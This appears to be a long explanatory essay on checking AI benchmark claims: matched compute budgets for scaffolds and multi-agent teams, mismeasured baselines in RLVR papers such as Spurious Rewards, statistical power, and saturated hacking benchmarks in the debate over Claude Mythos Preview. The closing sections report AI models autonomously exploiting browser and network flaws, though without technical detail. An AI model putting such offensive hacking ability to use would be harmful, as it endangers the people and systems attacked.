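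Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, an earlier system called ADAS and independent sampling on questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They used each method to choose a scaffold on the 2024 questions, then tested that scaffold on the 2025 questions. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for all three methods. All three were also less accurate on the 2025 questions than majority voting, a scaffold that needs no search. It asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. Majority voting's accuracy fell by only about 5%, so harder questions explain only part of the drop for the other three.

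Much of the rest comes from luck in picking the top scorer among many scaffolds. Each scaffold was tested on only 30 questions, three times each, so a lucky one could easily come first. When the researchers tested the chosen scaffolds ten times, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling. They then had independent sampling retest its most promising candidates before choosing one. This careful selection helped more than a cleverer search, but the resulting scaffold was only about as good as the ten-answer vote, which anyone can write in a few lines of code.

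### Removing the hierarchy from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Matching budgets is harder when the new part is inside the model. When ARC Prize replaced the two modules of Sapient's Hierarchical Reasoning Model with an ordinary transformer, it kept the number of parameters the same, at about 27 million, but the hierarchical version used more computation. ARC Prize also did not try to tune the transformer's settings. Both differences favour the hierarchy, so it may contribute less than the gap of about five points between the two versions.

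The refinement loop mattered much more. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points over none, and eight passes doubled the score of a single pass. Most of this benefit came during training. A model trained with many refinements scored over 15 points higher even with only one pass at test time. The model also trains on the worked examples that come with each test puzzle, though not on the answers it has to give. When ARC Prize dropped all the other training puzzles, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of the performance therefore came from learning the particular puzzles in the test, which is a less general ability than "hierarchical reasoning" suggests.

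Sapient's researchers discussed the work with ARC Prize, which reports their response on how the model identifies puzzles. When answering, the model receives a puzzle's identification number instead of its worked examples. It must have learned in training what that number stands for, so it cannot attempt a puzzle it has not trained on. The researchers replied that they had tried showing the examples directly, and that this worked well on larger sets of similar puzzles but significantly worse on the small ARC set. ARC Prize did not repeat those experiments. The reply is a reasonable defence of the identification numbers, but it does not address the finding about the hierarchy.

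A later model makes that finding more convincing. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model keeps the repeated refinement but uses one network instead of two, with about 7 million parameters. According to ARC Prize, it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, while Sapient had reported 41% for its two-network model, which is four times the size. This suggests that the second network is not essential to that level of performance.

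The smaller model's score also depends on voting. The model answers 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, such as rotated ones, and takes a vote among the answers. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that voting adds 10.75 points to the accuracy of a single pass. A comparison with a model that answers only once would wrongly credit those points to the network's design.

### One agent with the same tokens

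Claims about teams of AI agents often have this problem. The demand for cost-matched tests of agents goes back to *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues, which argued that focusing on accuracy without regard to cost produces needlessly complex agents.

A debate between agents shows how quickly the costs grow. Suppose K agents answer a question, and in each later round every agent reads the others' latest answers and writes a new one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many single answers the same tokens would buy:

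number of answers = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of tokens in a single call that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the result is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20. This debate should therefore be compared with a vote among 20 independent answers, but many announcements compare it with a single answer.

Even a much smaller vote can beat a debate. In a study by Choi and others that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate of this shape scored 71.5%, which is 4.5 points higher. A simple vote among the first answers the five agents gave, before reading each other's, scored 74.7%. The vote uses only answers the debate had already produced, so the comparison cleanly isolates the effect of the discussion, which lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on average.

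Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 cases in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported a repeated-sampling baseline. In 53 of these cases, the system did not beat that stronger baseline. It did in the other 70, although a system that beats a baseline of a few samples may not beat one given the same budget as the system.

In theory, splitting work among agents should help little, because an agent's message cannot contain more information about the answer than the agent had when it wrote it. One agent that sees everything and uses it perfectly therefore cannot do worse than a team that passes messages. Real models do not use everything perfectly, and Tran and Kiela tested them with context that was harder to use. The single agent was ahead of a team working in sequence when random tokens replaced 30% of the originals, but the team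 was clearly better at 70%. On unaltered questions, the single agent's lead also nearly vanished at large budgets. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6% and the best team scored 42.3%.

Systems that design their own teams have done particularly badly. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared six of these systems with a vote among five answers from one model. The vote generally did as well or better, except on a set of very hard mathematics questions, and it often cost less than a tenth as much. The researchers also found that seven of the 14 final designs produced by one system, AFlow, just ran the same question three times and combined the answers. Another system, DyLAN, scored slightly higher when every agent had the plain role of "assistant" (54.4%) than when the agents had specialist roles (53.4%).

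But the same paper also reports a large gain from a team of agents that the researchers designed by hand for a set of financial puzzles that split naturally into parts. One agent worked out the structure of the puzzle, others looked up prices and did the calculations, and an ordinary program handed out the work and made the final comparison. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 57.0% with the vote to 96.5% with the team, at a similar cost. This is a real advantage at a matched budget, but it may not come from having several agents, because the team also had its designers' knowledge of the task and a program that makes the final comparison without error. The paper lacks an ablation that gives one agent the same program and instructions.

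Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, also found that whether extra agents help depends on the task. They compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, with matched amounts of computing. Compared with a single agent, teams ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis, which is easy to divide, to 70.0% worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. They suggest a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent gets about 45% of the tasks right.

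Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tried that rule on simulated customer service. They gave a single agent and a team of agents the same budget of written tokens. The single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so a limit on total tokens would mostly have penalized the team for rereading the same instructions. The team scored 28 points lower on average, and 13 and 22 points lower in the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit. Without any limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times the single agent's usual number of tokens.

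However, Yang and Shi disclose that the planning agent never saw descriptions of the tools the other agent was using, and that about three quarters of its instructions to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. They had built a fix but did not rerun the main experiment with it. Their result is evidence against this particular team of agents, and a better-built team might do better. Google raised the same objection to the first outside tests of AlphaChip.

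A team of agents can also be worth using when nobody has matched the budgets. In *ST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific research tasks, the best automatically generated team scored 21.1 percentage points higher than GPT-5 answering in one turn, and took about 4.5 times as long. Another team scored 18.4 points higher and took 1.85 times as long. A laboratory that needs the best available answer might accept the extra time for either. But GPT-5 had only one turn, so the comparison cannot show whether the teams' organisation helped or whether GPT-5 would have gained as much from a few more attempts.

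## Re-measuring the starting model and allowing for chance: reasoning

When a laboratory announces a better way to train a model, the baseline is the same model before that training. The fifth check is whether the researchers measured the starting model as carefully as the trained one, and whether the gap between their scores is larger than chance would produce.

A carelessly measured "before" score can make a model seem to have improved at reasoning when it hasn't. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems but writes 15 of its correct answers in a form that the marking program cannot read, so it scores 45%. If training teaches it only to write answers in the right form, its score rises to 60%, and the developers announce a 15-point gain in reasoning.

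### Training on answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the training method behind reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The model writes several answers to a problem, usually in mathematics or programming, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If 2 of 8 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the right answers a little more likely and those in the wrong answers a little less likely. Because nobody has to grade the answers by hand, researchers can repeat this over thousands of problems.

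### Seven papers with low starting scores

In the spring of 2025, several papers reported that RLVR worked with hardly any correct information. One used a single training problem, and three rewarded the model for its own confidence. In another, *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards given at random, with even odds. Its score on MATH-500, 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct.

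In May 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, on seven of these widely shared papers. They compared each paper's score for the starting model with the score reported by the model's developer or an independent test. Most of the papers had reported a much lower score. Shao and colleagues started from 49.4%, but Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the same starting model at 64.3%, and two other research teams also got about 64%. In several of the seven papers, the trained model scored lower than the starting model had in other people's tests.

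Chandak and colleagues suspect that ordinary test settings lowered the starting models' scores. The marking program may miss answers in an unexpected format. The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, may be wrong for that model. A limit on length may cut some answers off. The prompt may also lack worked examples, which show an untrained model what kind of answer is wanted. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), one of the seven papers, reports that putting its single training problem into the prompt, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500.

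Shao and colleagues tested the untouched model with five prompts themselves:

| Prompt | Correct answers | Answers the marking program could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, used in the main experiments | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| The words "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| From SimpleRL-Zoo, another RLVR project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| From Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

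The placeholder text, which typesetters use to fill empty pages, did best, raising the score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards. Unreadable answers explain only part of the differences, since "Math Problem:" produced fewer readable answers than the default but more correct ones.

If the model really started at 64.3%, the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 points to 14.2, and the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 to 6.5. Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding the model just for putting an answer in a box, right or wrong, and that version would end up about a point below where it started. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, notes that a corrected baseline does not explain the whole gain.

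### Would a better set-up raise both scores?

This subtraction mixes two set-ups, because the "before" score now comes from one laboratory and the "after" score from another. A reader of the essay raised this objection. A better set-up might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, and then the gain would be as large as the papers claimed. To find out, someone would have to run the same test on the starting model and the trained one. Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' authors had not released the trained models. The reader suggested that the essay therefore showed only that the papers provided "insufficient evidence" for their conclusions, not that they were wrong, and Chandak and colleagues accepted that summary.

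An equal rise for both is possible but looks unlikely. It would put the model trained on correct rewards at about 93%, well above the 82.9% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for Alibaba's own fully trained version. Shao and colleagues also repeated their training with each of the five prompts. With the first three prompts in the table, the starting scores differed by up to 14 points, but the trained models reached similar scores. A better prompt therefore helped the untrained model much more than the trained one, as Chandak and colleagues had suspected.

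*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, links to the trained models, so outsiders can now run the missing comparison.

### Both scores from the same set-up

Hochlehnert and colleagues had already done this for other trained models that developers had published. They tuned the settings for each model separately and used one marking program for all. They averaged ten runs on small tests, such as the American competition AIME, which has only 30 questions a year, and three runs on larger ones.

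| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untouched | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| after SimpleRL-Zoo training | 22.7% | 10.7% | 76.9% |
| after LIMR training | 30.7% | 7.8% | 76.5% |
| after Oat-Zero training | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, untouched | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| after Open-RS3 training | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| after DeepScaleR training | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

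RLVR clearly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, by 12 to 15 points. It did much less for the DeepSeek model, which had already been trained on a larger model's written reasoning. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain. DeepScaleR was the only method that improved the DeepSeek model robustly across the tests.

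They also conclude that ordinary instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, usually beats RLVR, because Alibaba's own version of the Qwen model scored higher on MATH-500. But according to Shao and colleagues, Alibaba's version had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which weakens the comparison.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-tested trained models with one marking program and matched limits, averaging scores over 32 single answers per question. Open-RS3 scored 30.9% on AIME 2024, compared with a published 46.7%. The new score was close to Hochlehnert and colleagues' figure. Most of the other differences were smaller, and some re-test scores were higher than the published ones, including one NVIDIA model's score on a different competition, which was 6.4 points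 higher. Tu and colleagues treat these differences as a sign of how sensitive scores are to the set-up. The comparison included only trained models, so it cannot show how much each one gained from training.

A model's score can also rise because it declines to answer fewer questions, even if its reasoning is no better. On a set of factual questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave no usable answer to 2,492, while a version trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning left only 63 unanswered. On the questions both models attempted, accuracy was 17.4% for the original model and 17.1% for the trained one. A model trained only on written reasoning changed in much the same way, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause. In a much larger pair of models from DeepSeek, accuracy on the questions both attempted did rise, from 27.5% to 34.6%.

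### The same answer in a box

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of a gain comes from answer format alone. Papers often report that RLVR on mathematics also improves a model in other subjects, and they test this with multiple-choice questions. In one of Lyu's examples, which asks for a runner's average speed, the starting model ends its answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model puts the letter B in a box. Some marking programs check only the box, so they mark the starting model wrong and the trained model right.

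Lyu had each model answer the questions once and then marked the same text twice, first with programs copied from public code and then with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer in either place. Across four pairs of untouched and trained models with 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with the second program. After weighting, 82% of the reported gain came from format. The share was 77% when Lyu replaced the second program with language models that were not shown which model wrote each response.

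But the result depends heavily on the model. In a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, format explained only about 2% of the gain, because the starting model already boxed its answers when asked. On mathematics problems, the smaller models boxed nearly all their answers both before and after training, so format explained little of their gains. Lyu wrote the prompts and paired the marking programs with these tests, so the 82% does not apply directly to any published score.

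### How large a gap chance can produce

Re-measuring the starting model removes a systematic error. The scores still vary by chance, because a test contains only a sample of possible questions and because models choose their words partly at random. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a model that answers each of n questions once and gets a share p right, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

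At 50% accuracy on 30 questions, the standard error of a score is √(0.25/30), or about 9 points. The gap between two independent scores has a larger standard error, √(9.1² + 9.1²) ≈ 13 points, because both scores vary. Two equally good models would therefore often differ by 10 points, or three questions, and occasionally by 25.

To plan a test, researchers choose the smallest gain they want to detect and how often they are willing to be wrong. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting a real one. For two models near 50% accuracy and a true gap d, the number of questions for each model is

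n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25/d²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detecting a real gain. For a 5-point gap, d is 0.05 and n is about 1,570, which is more than fifty years of AIME questions. A test with 30 questions would detect a real 5-point gain only about 7% of the time. If such a test finds no significant improvement, the claim is unsupported, but the result is only very weak evidence that the claim is false.

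Hochlehnert and colleagues show how unstable scores on small tests are. Changing only the random seed, which determines the model's random choices, moved AIME 2024 scores by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature also moved them by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8. A developer who reports only the best of many runs adds a further error.

Averaging repeated runs reduces only the randomness in the model's answers. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 15 questions and a 10% chance of solving each of 15 others, its score has a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points between runs, and averaging ten runs cuts that to 1.7. But another competition would have set different questions, so the average still has a standard error of 7.5 points as an estimate of how well the model does on questions of this kind, compared with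 9.1 for a single run.

We can therefore use the ten-run averages to judge whether a model improved on these particular questions. DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 is about three times its run-to-run standard error of 2.6, while Open-RS3's gain of 1.0 point is only half its standard error. DeepScaleR also gained 8.0 points on the 2025 questions, so its improvement probably wasn't due to a chance fit with one year's problems.

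### Comparing question by question

Researchers can learn much more from the same test by giving both models the same questions and comparing the answers one question at a time. Some questions are hard for every model and others are easy for every model, and a paired comparison removes this source of variation. It relies only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't show which model is better.

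Suppose the untouched model solves 12 of 30 questions and the trained one solves 18. If we treat these as two independent scores, the 20-point gap is inconclusive, because two equally good models would show a gap at least this large more than 10% of the time. Now suppose the trained model solved the same 12 questions and 6 more. The models then disagree on six questions, and the trained model is right on all of them. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, so the probability that all six favour the same model is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. Comparing the answers question by question therefore gives much stronger evidence of a difference than the totals alone.

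The number of questions needed depends on how often the models disagree. If s is the share of questions that only one of them solves, then roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × s/d²

Two unrelated models near 50% accuracy disagree on about half the questions, so detecting a 5-point gap between them again takes about 1,570 questions. A model and its trained version usually disagree less often. If they disagree on 25% of the questions, detecting the same gap takes about 780 questions, and at 15% it takes about 470.

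Readers need the individual answers to make this comparison, but papers usually publish only totals. Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release every answer along with the trained models, which would also have let others check the marking.

However, pairing and larger tests do not correct a bad prompt. If a poor set-up lowers the starting model's score by 15 points, testing it on a million questions gives a more precise score that is still 15 points too low.

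### Problems the model had already seen

A model's training data may also include the test questions, because developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, including published problems and their solutions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none exactly and answered 2% correctly.

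Memorised answers should raise the score before training as well as after it, so contamination alone does not produce a gain. Wu and colleagues think that the training made the model better at retrieving what it had memorised. To test this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems out of random numbers and operations, which no model can have seen. Exact answers are often long decimals, so they gave partial credit for coming close. For a correct answer b and a model's answer a, the reward was approximately

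reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

If the correct answer is 100 and the model says 100.2, the reward is 1 − 0.1 − 0.001, or about 0.9.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily, and its typical answer eventually earned a higher reward than the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. This is good evidence that correct rewards teach arithmetic and random ones do not. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the gains on MATH-500, because being new to the model is not the only way long calculations differ from competition problems.

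Rewards given by coin toss can raise a score because they strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Shao and colleagues attribute this to a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far a token's probability can move in one update, often to 20% in either direction. When random updates carry a probability past a limit, the rule tends to bring it back. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 85%. It can never pass its upper limit of 102%, so the rule sometimes pushes it up but never down. A token at 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, and the pushes roughly cancel out.

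Researchers disagree about which habit matters. Shao and colleagues emphasise writing solutions as computer code, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B did in 65% of its answers before training and more than 90% afterwards. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and the others 28.0%. If those rates had stayed the same, switching entirely to code would have raised the score from 49.4% to 60.9%, only about half of the 21.4-point gain. The rest must have another source, such as better answers within each group or more readable ones.

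In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), the model trained on spurious rewards improved only marginally on LiveMathBench, which supports the memory explanation. The research review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists a third explanation, that strong models can benefit from random rewards even without contamination. It describes the question as open.

Shao and colleagues now state in their summary that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a control for other methods. If a new kind of reward raises a Qwen model's score by 22 points and random rewards raise it by 21, the new reward accounts for about one point of the gain.

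### Does the training add reasoning ability?

The re-measured results leave little doubt that RLVR can raise accuracy, including on new problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a version of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B trained with RLVR. It scored 15.7% on AIME 2025, compared with zero for the original model and 7.3% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The competition took place after Alibaba released these Qwen models.

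The remaining dispute is whether training gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably. In 2025 Yue and others let models answer each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the starting models caught up and often overtook them when given many. Yue and others concluded that the training mainly helps a model find solutions it could already produce.

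Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that a model with many attempts can guess the right answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the answer to a given question. Wen and colleagues therefore counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was also correct. They had another language model judge the reasoning several times and inspected doubtful cases by hand. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of the starting model on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. It had little or no advantage on MATH-500 and two other tests.

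The judge is a small model and may prefer the fuller explanations that trained models write, which would favour RLVR. The programming results don't depend on a judge, because the researchers could run the code. A working program is also very hard to guess. A trained model kept its lead over its starting model on most versions of the programming test too, even with many attempts. This is fairly strong evidence that RLVR can sometimes extend what a model can do, at least within a practical number of attempts.

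In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked at which parts of the answers produce the gain. Their training raised a small Qwen3 model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the answers, but replaced its first-choice token with the trained model's wherever the two differed, which was about 4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, which is about 90% of the gain from training. Most of the gain apparently comes from changing a few tokens, although each change affects everything the model writes afterwards.

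The trained model nearly always began with the word "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues made the original model start with that word, with no other help, its accuracy rose to 13.2%. The other inserted tokens added 5.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.6). With one answer per problem and two separate sets of 120 problems, the interval would have been about 9 points on either side, too wide to rule out zero. Zhang and colleagues got a much narrower interval by using 16 answers per problem and comparing accuracy on the same problems.

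Most of these experiments used open models of at most 32 billion parameters and far less training than the largest companies can afford, so they can't settle what longer training does to larger models. But they show how much the measured gain depends on the baseline. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the gain from training was 6.1 points instead of 9.3 when the baseline was an untouched model that starts with "Alright".

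## Checking that the test can tell two systems apart: hacking ability

The sixth check is whether the tasks are the right difficulty to separate the two systems. If both get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, the comparison can end in a tie even with plenty of questions and a carefully measured starting model.

### When tasks are too easy or too hard

Test designers often use a logistic curve to describe the chance that a system with ability a solves a task of difficulty b:

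P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Suppose the old model has an ability of 1 and the new one an ability of 2.

| Tasks | Difficulty | Old model | New model | Tasks needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | −3 | 98% | 99% | about 1,500 |
| Well chosen | 1.5 | 38% | 62% | about 60 |
| Very hard | 8 | 0.1% | 0.2% | about 11,000 |

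The last column gives the number of tasks each model would have to attempt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The new model is better by the same amount in every row, but the difference is easy to detect only in the middle row. When scores bunch near the top of a test, the test has a ceiling effect, and a benchmark with this problem is called saturated. Bunching near zero is called a floor effect.

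The ceiling can be well below 100% because some tasks are impossible or badly worded. If 5% of the tasks have no correct solution, a model that scores 94% can improve by at most one percentage point.

Scores on hacking tests have risen quickly. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level hacking tasks of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a new model from Anthropic succeeded 73% of the time.

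### Anthropic's claim about Mythos

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, describing "a substantial leap" in cybersecurity capabilities. It judged the model too dangerous to release, but gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software first. This programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in usage credits.

Most outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos model. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted a cybersecurity specialist who suspected hype because it was unclear under what conditions the model had found flaws and how much people had helped.

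The claim covers both finding software flaws that nobody has noticed and exploiting them, which means turning them into working attacks. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) compares these skills to lockpicking. Finding a flaw is like noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, and exploiting it is like making a pick that opens the lock. The evidence for the two skills is very different, and *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assesses them separately.

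### Exploiting known flaws

Within a month, Mythos's lead seemed to have disappeared. AISI had tested it on a "cyber range", a simulated company network that the model has to take over in 32 steps. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed this range in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos. GPT-5.5 was ahead on a set of capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small practice system and retrieve hidden text. The public could already use GPT-5.5 and no disaster had followed, so sceptics concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated.

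Epoch AI found two faults in this comparison. One was that some of the tests used an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the Glasswing partners received a stronger one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the same range in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no other model had completed, in 3 of 10 runs. These samples are still so small that two equally good models would differ by at least as much as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time.

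The other fault was saturation, meaning many of the tests were too easy for either model to show a lead. AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks, for example, included six that would take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it solved the sixth when AISI lifted a limit on its computing budget.

AISI limits each attempt at a task in the set to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their "time horizon", the length of task (in expert working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. The limit makes models comparable, but only on what they can do with a small token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the time horizon of the best models at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The longer estimate is an extrapolation if the longest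 task in the set is still 12 hours, the figure AISI reported earlier.

A small budget can also reduce every model's score to zero. No model that AISI tested finished the 32-step range with less than 30 million tokens, so at 10 million the best and worst would both have completed zero runs. AISI gets more information from such a test by counting steps. In its first tests, Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best, completed 16. A count of finished runs would have shown this difference much less precisely.

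The floor was misleading in another way on Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The early version of Mythos never finished it because it got stuck in the ordinary office network that came before the industrial equipment. A reader could easily have concluded instead that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

### Harder tests

Anthropic later explained that no public exploit benchmark had been hard enough for Mythos at its release. Two harder ones appeared within weeks. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 already patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Epoch AI describes its scoring as a ladder, with credit for partial progress up to full control. One of its creators, writing for the security company Bugcrowd, says it grew out of the public argument over Mythos, in which some articles announced the end of human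 security work and others dismissed the model as hype. *ExploitGym* has 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other programs.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score out of 16, with occasional human hints | 9.90 | 5.51 |
| ExploitBench, average score out of 16, no hints | 9.55 | 4.30 |
| ExploitBench, flaws on which the model reached the top level, out of 41 | 21 | 2 |
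| ExploitGym, working exploits out of 898 | 157 | 120 |

The ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Both tests show Mythos ahead, but the size of the "leap" depends on the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of its flaws permit the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch AI therefore counts about 584 of the 898 as solvable, which puts Mythos at 27% and GPT-5.5 at 21%. On the logistic scale above, this is a difference in ability of about 0.35. Scores at the top level of ExploitBench imply a difference of about 3. Perhaps Mythos is unusually good at exploiting browser flaws, or the two tests gave the models different amounts of help.

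Mythos also costs much more to run. Most of these scores come from one attempt at each task, so they do not show how far a cheaper model could catch up if the same money were spent on repeated attempts.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to exploit vulnerabilities, into one index. The version of Mythos that the partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this good would have arrived around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The two intervals overlap, so we can be more confident that Mythos beat the trend than about how far it beat GPT-5.5. Much of the jump came from the two new benchmarks, AISI's ranges and a test that Anthropic designed itself.

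Anthropic's own comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours says that in this comparison Mythos produced 181 fully working exploits of a version of the Firefox browser and Opus 4.6 produced two. With only two successes, the older model scored near the minimum, so the ratio of about 90 to 1 is very uncertain, but chance can't explain a gap this large.

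Mythos was better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws, but the first public tests were too easy to show it. The models' tie on those tests therefore did not prove that the claims about Mythos were hype.

### Finding new flaws: a better model or more searching

Measuring how well models find flaws is harder. Epoch AI knows of no unsaturated public benchmark for this skill, so it counted the flaws that 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 monthly level in April and 262% above it in May.

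The rise began when Mythos arrived, but so did the spending. The count depends on both:

flaws found = amount of searching × flaws found per unit of searching

A bigger budget raises the first number, and a better model raises the second. May's count was 3.62 times the 2025 level. That increase could come from 3.62 times as much searching with an equally good model, a model 3.62 times as good with no extra searching, or a model 1.9 times as good with 1.9 times as much searching. Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits and OpenAI was paying for a similar programme, so searching certainly increased, but nobody has published by how much. Model quality is confounded with spending, meaning that the two changed together and we can't separate their effects with these data.

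By Wiblin's rough estimate, Firefox's developers fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025. That rose to about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when they began using a new scaffold with the older Opus 4.6. In April they fixed 423, about six and a half times as many, and Mythos found 271 of them. The first increase happened before Mythos, so it must have come from the scaffold, the older model or extra effort. The second coincided with the change of model, which suggests that Mythos helped a lot, but the developers may also have searched more in April.

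The partners' reports are favourable. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos as equal to elite security researchers, and Amazon's cloud division found it better than earlier models. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that less than three weeks of work with advanced models matched a year of ordinary penetration testing, but those models included OpenAI's. As Epoch AI points out, the partners had received free credits, so they were not neutral.

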